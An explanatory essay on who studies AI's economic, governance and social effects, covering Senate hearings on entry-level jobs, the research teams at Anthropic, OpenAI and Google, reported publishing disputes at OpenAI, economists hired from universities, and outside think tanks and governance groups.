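# Who analyses advanced AI's economic, governance and social effects, and who pays for independent work

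## What does it mean to own the analysis of AI's effects?

Research on the effects of artificial intelligence covers how AI systems affect work, institutions and daily life once people use them. Economists do much of it, alongside political scientists, lawyers, education researchers and sociologists, and governments, employers and charitable donors act on the results. A large part comes from frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build the most capable general AI models. University groups that take money from those companies produce another part, as do organisations funded by fortunes made in technology. Anyone who relies on this research therefore also has to judge how far the researchers depend on the parties they study.

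A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the workforce on July 29, 2026. Its chairman, Jim Banks, said in his opening remarks that entry-level hiring was somewhat weaker, that AI was one cause among several, and that some researchers partly blamed the Federal Reserve (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). A senator who wanted to know who was behind these findings could have started with the footnotes of one witness, Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) saw the clearest ground for concern among workers aged 22 to 25 entering AI-exposed occupations, where current AI systems can perform or assist with many of the tasks. She cited two studies, one by economists at Anthropic and the other by three economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, who have since updated theirs as *Canaries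 in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

Among the doubters she cited, Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame rising interest rates. Both work for Google, Curto Millet as its chief economist. Palagashvili reprinted one of their charts with a caption that names the two authors and the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank that published them, but not their employer. (The think tank itself names Google in the first lines of the article.)

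So a careful senator would have found AI company staff on both sides of the argument. Their involvement does not make either side wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a check on interest rates that the two Google economists suggested, and thank them for it. Palagashvili also drew on Federal Reserve staff and on academics with no obvious link to an AI company. Still, several of the people working most closely on the question had an employer or a funder with a stake in the answer.

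### What ownership can mean

An institution can own a question by employing the people who study it. Google employs Iscenko and Curto Millet, and Anthropic has its own economists. When an AI company's employees study AI's effects, their work is in-house research.

Holding the data is a different and possibly stronger form of control. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), Keith Sonderling of the US Labor Department said that "the government does not have the data" and that the large technology companies do, along with the big employers that AI will affect most. His department has signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, and he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those now sharing data.

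PBS (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's impact on jobs and the economy. Whoever pays for research can often choose the topics too, but sometimes others choose them. A foundation may give an unrestricted grant, which leaves topic, method and conclusions to the researcher, and a conference organiser with little money can still set the topic that forty economists work on for a year.

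Finally, somebody may have a duty to produce an answer, as the Labor Department does for jobs in the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the department to lead a continuing federal effort to evaluate AI's effect on the labour market, according to *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes the result as a research lab that will bring together public and private data sets. In spring 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that much of the work so far had gone into collecting data, and that recruiting private partners with rich data was a top priority.

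Decades ago, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield made a related distinction in *The Culture of Public Problems*. He separated ownership of a public problem, roughly the power to define what sort of problem it is, from political responsibility for dealing with it. On entry-level jobs, the two are now largely separate, because the department with a duty to answer lacks the data held by companies that have no such duty.

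According to Palagashvili, estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 percent to 78 percent, depending on the data source and on what counts as use. She wants four federal agencies to publish a joint annual report because each has only part of the information. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) quotes another speaker, Justin Heck of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work, who warned that firms automating the demanding parts of a job may be dismantling the pipeline that produces their future managers. The worry is plausible, but nobody at the hearing was responsible for reporting a year later whether this had happened.

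### Economic, governance and social questions

The questions fall into three rough groups. Economic questions concern work and wealth, such as whether employers hire fewer beginners once AI can do beginners' tasks, or how workers and the owners of capital share the gains from AI. Governance questions concern rules, institutions and power, including who should check a company's safety claims before it releases a model, and whether control over AI gives a handful of firms or governments power that nobody can contest. Social questions concern how people learn, relate to one another and argue in public, such as whether students who rely on AI end up knowing less, and what long daily conversations with a chatbot do to a person's friendships.

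Economic, governance and social effects overlap, since a person who loses a job may also lose a sense of purpose. Grouping them this way is useful mainly because the evidence for each comes from different places. Economists who study jobs can use payroll records and official surveys that existed long before ChatGPT. Much of the best evidence on chatbots and friendship is in records of how people use an AI product, which are held by the company that runs it. Governance questions often depend less on data than on judgement about how institutions behave, so the choice of topic and who pays the researcher probably matter more there than access to records.

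Formal responsibility is uneven in the same way. Governments have a department for employment, but it is much harder to say which office should tell the public how AI affects friendship.

### Five kinds of dependence

Analysis is independent, as the term is used here, when the people who produce it do not depend on the parties they study for money, data, future jobs, permission to publish or choice of topic. Hardly anyone is fully independent in all five ways. The Stanford payroll study is a good test case because it discloses so much.

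- Money covers salaries, grants, fees and gifts in kind. The study had support from the Stanford lab, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Support* page lists Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and dozens of other backers, including the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. A long list probably weakens any single funder's hold. It also includes several firms that sell AI.
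- Data dependence exists when a study could not happen without records that one party controls. ADP, a payroll company, supplied the employment records under an agreement that bars the authors from making them public. To separate jobs where AI replaces tasks from jobs where it assists, Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on Anthropic's own classification of what people ask its model Claude to do.
- Future employment is the hardest to document, because a hope leaves no paper trail. A young economist may expect the best-paid jobs in the field to be at AI companies and may write accordingly, or may not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Advisory Group* includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the people page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists OpenAI's chief economist. That shows researchers and possible employers in close contact. It is no evidence that anyone trimmed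 a finding.
- Permission to publish ranges from a full veto to a narrow right of review. ADP may review the paper to stop the release of confidential information, which is at the narrow end. An employee whose company must clear a paper before it appears is much nearer the other.
- Choice of topic can pass to a funder in small steps. Under the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program*, a member company that gives extra money may ask that it go to a particular research area or a named professor. The programme's director decides, and the results go to the public as well as to the members.

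ADP appears in more than one of these places: it supplies the data, may review the paper, belongs to the affiliate programme and sponsors an unrelated project at the lab. The paper discloses all this, so a reader can weigh it. Of the five, only future employment would normally go unmentioned in a disclosure statement.

A researcher who gains independence in one respect can lose it in another. This happened in a large study of Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election, which Meta, the owner of both platforms, ran with outside academics. The academics refused any money from the company. Joshua Tucker, who co-chaired their group, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that the refusal "was crucial to our independence." Meta likewise wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual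 independence throughout."

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner explained that academics who work with a platform often become its temporary employees, which gives them access to the raw data. The academics on this project refused the pay and so gave up that access. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers.

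The academics did control the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it ruled out experiments that would have tried new features on the platforms. Its researchers also influenced the order of work by recommending that the team first finish the experiments that, as they told Wagner in interviews, would probably show the smallest effects. Headlines then suggested that Facebook was not to blame. Wagner would not call the recommendation manipulative, since those experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a top journal. The financial separation was also incomplete, because Meta paid the costs of the study, though it did not pay the academics.

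Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, calling it "independence by permission." His description is compatible with Meta's, because the company was talking mostly about who got paid and who answered to whom, while Wagner was talking about who had the power to refuse.

### How the field began

Academic economists organised early. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research network, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and published the papers in 2019. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe that volume as mainly about narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the 2017 conference that he expected computers eventually to do almost everything people could do.

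Work on governance, by contrast, grew out of worry about catastrophe. Around 2020 Allan Dafoe, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described AI governance as a new and relatively neglected field about how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI. Many of his readers had become interested because they feared a superintelligent machine. Dafoe asked them to also take seriously two other pictures: a world of many interacting AI systems, and AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. In those pictures, much of the danger is structural. The combustion engine, for example, led to urban sprawl and climate change, and it is hard to blame either on one culprit. This affects who answers for AI's effects, because harms with no culprit also tend to have no one responsible for studying them.

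Dafoe also guessed that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from trained people, networks, credibility and advisers ready when a decision comes, rather than from the findings. If he was right, a funder in this area is building a profession as much as commissioning papers, and checking individual papers for bias would miss most of the funder's influence. Dafoe later went to work for Google DeepMind.

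The two strands came closer together in 2024. After a workshop at Asilomar in California that March, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drafted *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda whose nine areas range from economic growth to geopolitics, AI safety and the meaning of life without work. The Stanford lab paid for it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The economists took this definition from Holden Karnofsky, who set it out in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The lab lists the foundation among its supporters under both names. The economists therefore used a funder's concept in an academic agenda and cited it openly. It is unclear whether they would have chosen a different one without the money.

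A second agenda followed in 2025, organised around nine "Grand Challenges", and that September the NBER held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation support the NBER programme behind it. The organisers asked each author to assume that the technology arrives and to work out what follows. Somebody ought to study that case, and Agrawal and colleagues concede that the technology's timing and feasibility are uncertain, but the organisers did decide in advance which question a group of leading economists would work on. NBER guidelines also rule out policy recommendations, so contributors could work out how a government might tax AI systems but could not use the volume to urge one to do it.

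## What do AI companies study about their own effects, and what do they publish?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ economists to study how AI affects work. Anthropic also pays people to study security threats and how chatbots influence the way people think. The companies put these researchers in different parts of their organisations, which determines whom a researcher with bad news has to convince.

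### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic merged three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of their abilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the institute under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute had around 30 staff at launch. Early recruits included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, who leads work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Anton Korinek, a co-author of the academic research agenda on transformative AI, joined the economists.

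In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team, run by Sarah Heck, which works on subjects where the company already has a position, such as export controls and model transparency. Research and policy advocacy therefore have separate heads, which gives the researchers some distance from the people who argue Anthropic's case in Washington. But both groups work for Anthropic, and Clark is one of its founders.

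Anthropic (2026) published the institute's research agenda in May, with four areas:

- Economic diffusion covers who adopts AI, how the gains might be shared, and how anyone becomes an expert if AI takes over the junior work through which paralegals and analysts now learn. It also includes an unusual question for a company to raise: whether AI firms, working with government, could slow the spread of AI in particular sectors, much as central banks use interest rates, and whether the public would benefit.
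- Threats and resilience covers AI's use in cyberattacks, biological weapons and surveillance, and whether the technology favours attackers over defenders.
- "AI systems in the wild" is about users. One question is what happens to a population's beliefs when a large part of it consults the same few models.
- AI-driven R&D is about AI systems that help to build their successors. The researchers want to measure how much this speeds up progress, and to work out who could slow it down and how.

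Some honest answers to these questions would be bad for Anthropic's business, such as a finding that the public would gain from slower adoption in law or accounting. But the list includes nothing on the market power or lobbying of the companies that build AI. I would not expect a company to volunteer for that research, so somebody else will have to do it.

The main regular output is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic plans to publish it more often and in finer detail, as an early warning of disruption. It also expects the institute's work to influence its decisions and to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is charged with keeping the company's conduct in line with humanity's long-term interests. The trust helped develop the agenda. Outside economists, including Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, sit on an Anthropic council that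 advises on the economic research.

Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economists, told a Harvard audience in September that he wants to help the company see where public benefit and commercial interest diverge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). His team is testing whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards assisting workers rather than replacing them, though he does not know whether that is possible.

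Anthropic has promised to report candidly and to share as much as it can. It did not specify in the launch statement or the agenda who approves papers for release, or on what grounds a manager may withhold one.

### OpenAI's Economic Research team

OpenAI started earlier. In March 2022, before releasing ChatGPT, it published *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022), about its programming model Codex, and invited outside researchers to collaborate. Its economists later worked under Pamela Mishkin in a group called AGI Readiness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, on leave from Duke University, as its first chief economist, and the economists began reporting to him.

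OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* describes how the company's economists choose their work. They study the labour market, including layoffs; how organisations adopt AI and where adoption stalls; and how changes in the technology could transform the economy, including the distribution of economic power. They call themselves a small team within an AI lab and tell readers not to treat them as the only source of truth.

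The OpenAI team publishes a lot. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a September report on people who use AI for tasks outside their normal occupation, suggests that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), a data release from October, covers 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. Outsiders can download the data and match them to other economic statistics, so the release is useful even to readers who distrust OpenAI's own account of it. The team also takes on academics part-time as "economists in residence", who lead their own projects.

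OpenAI has a separate essay platform, which it says is for "independent voices". *The future of the firm*, by Asirvatham and Mokski, appears there with a note that the views are theirs and not OpenAI's. Both manage teams at OpenAI, so they are not independent of the company, even though it has not adopted their argument.

Chatterji's reporting line has attracted more criticism than anything the team has published. WIRED reported in December 2025 that he reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises that report, adds that Lehane worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and has a reputation as an expert in damage control. An economist with an awkward result would therefore work for someone whose own boss manages the company's reputation. This arrangement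 is worse than having a separate head of research and would be easy to change, though it does not prove interference.

### Google's economists

Google's economists work in more than one part of the company. Fabien Curto Millet, the chief economist, and Zanna Iscenko wrote the article attributing weak entry-level hiring to interest rates. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, advertised in January for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London. Business Today (2026) reported that the job is to study how an economy might function after AGI, including who would hold power and resources.

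In July, Google released a report on AI use that concluded AI is helping workers, not replacing them. Tiku (2026) noted in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that major news outlets repeated this conclusion in their headlines. On the same day as Google's release, the Pew Research Center reported that 49 percent of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. There is no evidence that Google planned the timing.

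### The companies' case

The companies' first argument for studying their own effects is that they have access outsiders lack. Anthropic says its institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and compares the work to safety research, which it has long believed requires close contact with the most advanced models.

The best evidence for this is a study of Anthropic's own workplace, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues counted the hours worked by interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an employee. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The researchers also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Checking the results became the bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would need half their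 working week to read everything their agents produced. Nobody outside the company could have measured this, and the findings give other firms some warning in case they come to work the same way.

It is less clear whether they will, because Anthropic's staff are unusual. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed them and the American public for *The AI expectations gap*. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults. People who build a product, believe in it and have strong reasons to use it will probably reorganise their work sooner than staff at a hospital or an insurance office.

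Access to company data also helps less with forecasting than outsiders may assume. Mishkin, who left OpenAI in May 2026, told Tiku that researchers could not tell from ChatGPT conversation records that an outsourced worker was about to lose a job to an AI agent. They would have to watch the employer redesign its workflow.

The companies also argue that speed matters. Chatterji wrote in July that by publishing quickly his team helps policymakers and business leaders to act "while the window for making decisions is still open." This seems right to me, since a careful academic paper can take years to reach a journal, by which time the models it covers are obsolete. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation on AI and workers, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data. But publishing quickly also lets a company give the first account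 of its own effects, which is often the one that reaches the headlines.

### Unwelcome findings

According to Tiku, Clark told the podcast *Odd Lots* in May that Anthropic's research leaves everyone better informed, even when the results reflect badly on AI.

Wilmers and colleagues reported that junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. An earlier paper by the company's economists compared what AI could do in each occupation with what people used Claude for. It was one of the two papers that Liya Palagashvili cited to the Senate. State of AI, a site that summarises such research, gives the paper's main result as a 14 percent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 were hired into AI-exposed occupations. The economists called this fall barely statistically significant. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Korinek and colleagues modelled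 the US economy of 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range in their milder scenarios, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen in those where growth is faster than ever before. McCrory told the Harvard audience that he expects AI to widen inequality, because higher-paid people are the main adopters.

I would give these findings only some weight as evidence of candour, because news that AI can do a junior programmer's work helps a firm that sells AI to employers. Wilmers and colleagues published the decline in junior hiring alongside evidence that Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative. Such findings may reduce the company's goodwill in Congress, but they are unlikely to drive away customers.

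McCrory's disagreement with his own chief executive is more telling. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 McCrory published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect one within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the two positions. They are closer than the headline suggests, because Amodei had softened his forecast in May before hardening it again in June, and both men think young workers in exposed occupations are the most vulnerable. Still, McCrory publicly contradicted his employer's most famous claim about jobs and kept his post. A calming message about unemployment is also convenient for an AI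 company, but if both alarm and calm count as self-serving, the charge can't be tested. It is fairer to conclude that Anthropic's economists have real freedom on this question.

A harder test would be a finding that customers get little from the AI they pay for, or that regular use harms them. The nearest example is again about Anthropic's own staff. In August 2025 the company's Societal Impacts team surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. The engineers were getting much more done, but some worried about losing deeper technical skill or becoming less able to supervise the AI's work.

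The examples above all come from one company. OpenAI's best-known findings are more cheerful. Gizmodo mentions one that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to 杨's Chinese-language report *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"), Chatterji told central bankers at a forum in Sintra, Portugal, in the summer of 2026 that AI would not make workers superfluous and that software jobs had not fallen as many expected. He may well be right, but OpenAI's findings may also be mostly good news because the company is selective about what it publishes, as some former employees have suggested.

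### The dispute at OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years leading its policy research and then AGI Readiness. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives several reasons, including that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about because so many people scrutinised whatever OpenAI put out. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought the public was right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. Gizmodo later cited him as a former employee who had found the company's research review too harsh. In his own, milder account, he considered some limits on publishing reasonable in industry, said he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules, and still encouraged most people who could work there to do so.

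Tom Cunningham, a researcher on OpenAI's economics team, left in September 2025. His internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED learned of the message from its sources. Cunningham went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

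After he left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems with AI. WIRED made the affair public in December, reporting, based on four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic downsides and that at least two members of its economics team had resigned in recent months. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also includes the company's response that its economists continue to publish rigorous analysis useful to policymakers.

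Nobody seems to dispute that Cunningham left or that Kwon wrote the memo. It is less clear whether OpenAI suppressed findings. Gizmodo names no study that the company blocked, and four unnamed sources agreeing about a general tendency are weaker evidence than one dated paper that the company refused to publish. Kwon's memo can seem sensible, since a company that causes a problem arguably ought to work on fixing it. But economists often identify a problem years before anyone can solve it. The memo as reported doesn't require a solution with every piece of bad news, but if managers started to expect one, the bad news would come out late or not at all.

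Mishkin's criticism, which she made to Tiku after leaving OpenAI in May 2026, is instead that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which AI automates every worker. She thinks they therefore give too little attention to less dramatic possibilities, such as that jobs may get worse without disappearing, or that employers may use AI to justify restructuring. She had pushed OpenAI to share its internal data on how people use ChatGPT, but she does not claim that it suppressed her results. If she is right, a company's published papers could all be accurate and still give readers a distorted picture.

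### Professors on leave

By late July 2026, Anthropic had hired two well-known economists, Korinek from the University of Virginia and Chad Jones from Stanford, and Google had hired a third, Alexander Imas from the University of Chicago. All three are on leave from their universities and can return. Jones was also named to a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July; Anthropic said he serves there as an independent expert.

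Tiku reported that the economists get data and computing power they could not have at a university, along with better pay and possibly stock options, while the companies get able people who keep some of an outsider's authority. All three economists had already published work on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI, so their employers may have chosen people whose interests suited them, without needing to press anyone to change a conclusion.

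Kinder was confident that the new recruits would push their employers to release more data. But she thought the public would lose something if these experts could no longer speak freely, because few people know the technology well and have the trust of both the public and their peers.

So far Korinek, at least, has continued to speak publicly. In July he helped to organise a statement on AI signed by more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, quotes him on how hard it is to anticipate what comes next. He and Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's October survey of expectations. This is decent evidence against the fear that the hires would stop speaking publicly, but weaker evidence that they can say anything they like, since Anthropic itself keeps telling the public that AI is moving faster than people expect. A paper by one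 of them that Anthropic's management disliked would be more informative.

Research on an earlier wave of departures gives some reason to worry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers who moved from universities to industry published less and patented more. The top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. However, those scientists mostly left to build things, whereas Anthropic and Google hired the economists to produce research for decision-makers. The economists may publish as much as before, even if they choose from a narrower range of subjects.

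The hiring may also affect researchers who never leave their universities. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that merely knowing the companies are recruiting can restrict what researchers study and which policies they recommend. He said that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of a future in which they worked for Anthropic. This is one person's impression of one floor, but the effect he describes is plausible. Casper announced in May that he would never work for a large technology company, prompted by a friend on Capitol Hill who had claimed that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. If the friend is right, researchers who stay away from the companies lose some access to lawmakers as well as the salary.

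The most serious allegation in Tiku's article comes from Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, who said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had told them they could not publish. He did not much blame the companies. He said they were "not in the business of truth-telling" and compared them to Exxon, which would not let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change.

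Carson's account is second-hand. He did not say how many papers there were, and none of the academics speaks publicly in the article. He is also involved in the industry's political fights as chair of a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms, so he has an interest in the subject but is not clearly hostile to the industry. He declined to identify the firms in his account, so readers cannot check whether one of his backers was among them.

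## Who studies these questions outside the companies?

Universities, think tanks, specialist governance groups, critics of the industry and government bodies all study AI's effects from outside the companies. Nobody seems to have published a full list of them, even for the United States. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online database still in its test phase, is an attempt at one. It sorts everyone with a say in American AI policy under twelve headings, from chip makers to podcasts. The project also aims to build a political alliance out of the people it finds, so it is not a neutral census. For those who analyse AI's effects, the five types named above are enough, though the same person can belong to several.

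### Five types of institution

University centres and academic networks do much of the original measurement. The best known are the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the NBER. They usually release their findings as working papers, which other economists read first and a journal may publish years later. Even a working paper takes time. Economists presented their work on transformative AI to the NBER in September 2025, after doing the research, and one chapter of the resulting volume is dated January 2026. The Stanford lab and the payroll company ADP now also publish data faster through the Canaries Dashboard. According to Lichtenberg, it tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in close to real time.

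Academics cannot force anyone to hand over data, and they advance their careers by studying questions with clean answers. In *Economists, mobilize*, the METR researcher joelbkr complains that academia is "dropping the ball" and argues that studies of yesterday's AI are not a priority. He wants economists to work instead on how soon AI will sharply speed up its own development and how governments should respond. This is too dismissive of ordinary labour economics, because a government setting next year's unemployment benefits needs to know about the AI that employers already have. But he is probably right that few academics get promoted for studying a technology that does not exist yet.

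Think tanks such as Brookings, the Urban Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cover many policy fields and write for legislators, officials and journalists. Much of their work is explaining other people's research. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, for example, explains the Stanford payroll study and several others to policy readers.

Think tanks can also take up new research very quickly. On March 3, 2026, Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings, urged a Senate subcommittee to direct some federal research grants towards "pro-worker AI" (Muro, 2026). He cited an NBER working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson from the same year, which was at most nine weeks old. Two days later the economists' centre, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, announced the citation in *Testimony from Mark Muro* (2026).

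The weakness of this type is that its scholars seldom have their own data on how people use AI and tend to cite their colleagues. Thirteen of the 21 notes to Muro's testimony cite Brookings work. Muro also told the senators that the views were his own and not the institution's. This is normal at Brookings, and it means that the institution has no position it can be held to.

Specialist AI governance groups include GovAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Forethought, which studies how society might handle a transition to far more capable AI. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year, and 74 more took part in a three-month fellowship. Governments ask GovAI for advice on public policy, and AI companies ask it about their own safety and security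 policies.

These groups take on questions that hardly any economics department or statistical agency would study. In a GovAI report of December 2025, Luca Righetti tried to work out what an AI company's tests for biological misuse imply about the risk to the public. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. There are too few past cases to check such an estimate against. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on the risk, though, and a rough estimate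 with visible assumptions seems better than none.

The critical research institutes begin their analysis with the power of the companies. They include the AI Now Institute; Data & Society, which studies technology in social life; and the AI Disclosures Project, which works on what AI companies should have to reveal. Their likely readers are journalists, unions, campaigners and regulators. In June 2026 AI Now's co-executive director told the Senate Banking Committee that the industry endangers the American economy whether or not there is an AI bubble (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). A company is unlikely to show its records to its sharpest critics, so these institutes depend more than the others on public documents, interviews and leaks. Their conclusions are sometimes close to those of mainstream researchers.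 At the same hearing Rinehart (2026), who reviewed the economic evidence, said that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who gain from using it.

Public bodies are the slowest type and potentially the most authoritative. A statistical agency can survey a whole country repeatedly for decades. Central banks employ many economists, and institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test AI models directly. But official surveys were designed for other purposes. Palagashvili told the Senate in July that worker surveys don't show how AI changes the tasks within a job, and that agencies don't routinely link business surveys to data on hiring and earnings.

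From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act required organisations that use AI to train their staff in "AI literacy", although the term had no agreed definition. The European Commission, the OECD and the nonprofit Code.org then had to develop one together. Diplomatic Courier's *No Good AI Governance Without Good Measurement* gives this as an example of why think tanks and other outside groups matter, since they can move faster than a national statistical office.

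The types overlap, which can mislead readers. Sam Manning is a senior research fellow at GovAI and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), also a fellow of that think tank. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) combined measures of AI exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. They found that of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better placed than most to find other work. The NBER issued the study as a working paper and included it in its volume on transformative AI, and Brookings published an explanation called *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. A reader who saw the result in all these places might think that several institutions had confirmed it,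 but they all published the findings of the same two-person study.

### From a payroll file to a Senate hearing

The Stanford payroll study shows how much these types of organisation depend on one another. The American Enterprise Institute's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* reported the study's main result to policy readers: between 2022 and 2025, employment growth for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI was 13 percent lower than for those in less exposed ones.

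By April 2026 the finding had reached general newspapers. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reported it alongside Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs. Legis1's preview of a congressional hearing used a different number, a 6 percent fall since late 2022 in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed fields. Both numbers can be right, though a congressional aide could easily take them for rival estimates of the same thing. The 13 percent figure compares two groups of young workers, while the 6 percent figure is the fall in employment for one of them.

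At the July 29 hearing, Palagashvili weighed the evidence for the senators and added her own finding that, since early 2024, new businesses without employees and solo self-employment have risen disproportionately in AI-exposed sectors and occupations. She called this a pattern, not proof of a cause. It matters for the payroll study because a programmer who leaves a firm to work alone disappears from the firm's payroll but is still working.

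The senators heard about the problem through academics who had used a private company's records. They were considering a bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, that would have the Labor Department collect better data itself. Palagashvili called it a step in the right direction. According to Senator Banks's office, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center also supported the bill, and asked for common definitions so that researchers "compare apples to apples".

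Another witness, Ken Clark, quoted a Substack post that Molly Kinder wrote in May. Kinder expects a "messy middle" in which AI destroys jobs in particular occupations while total employment holds up.

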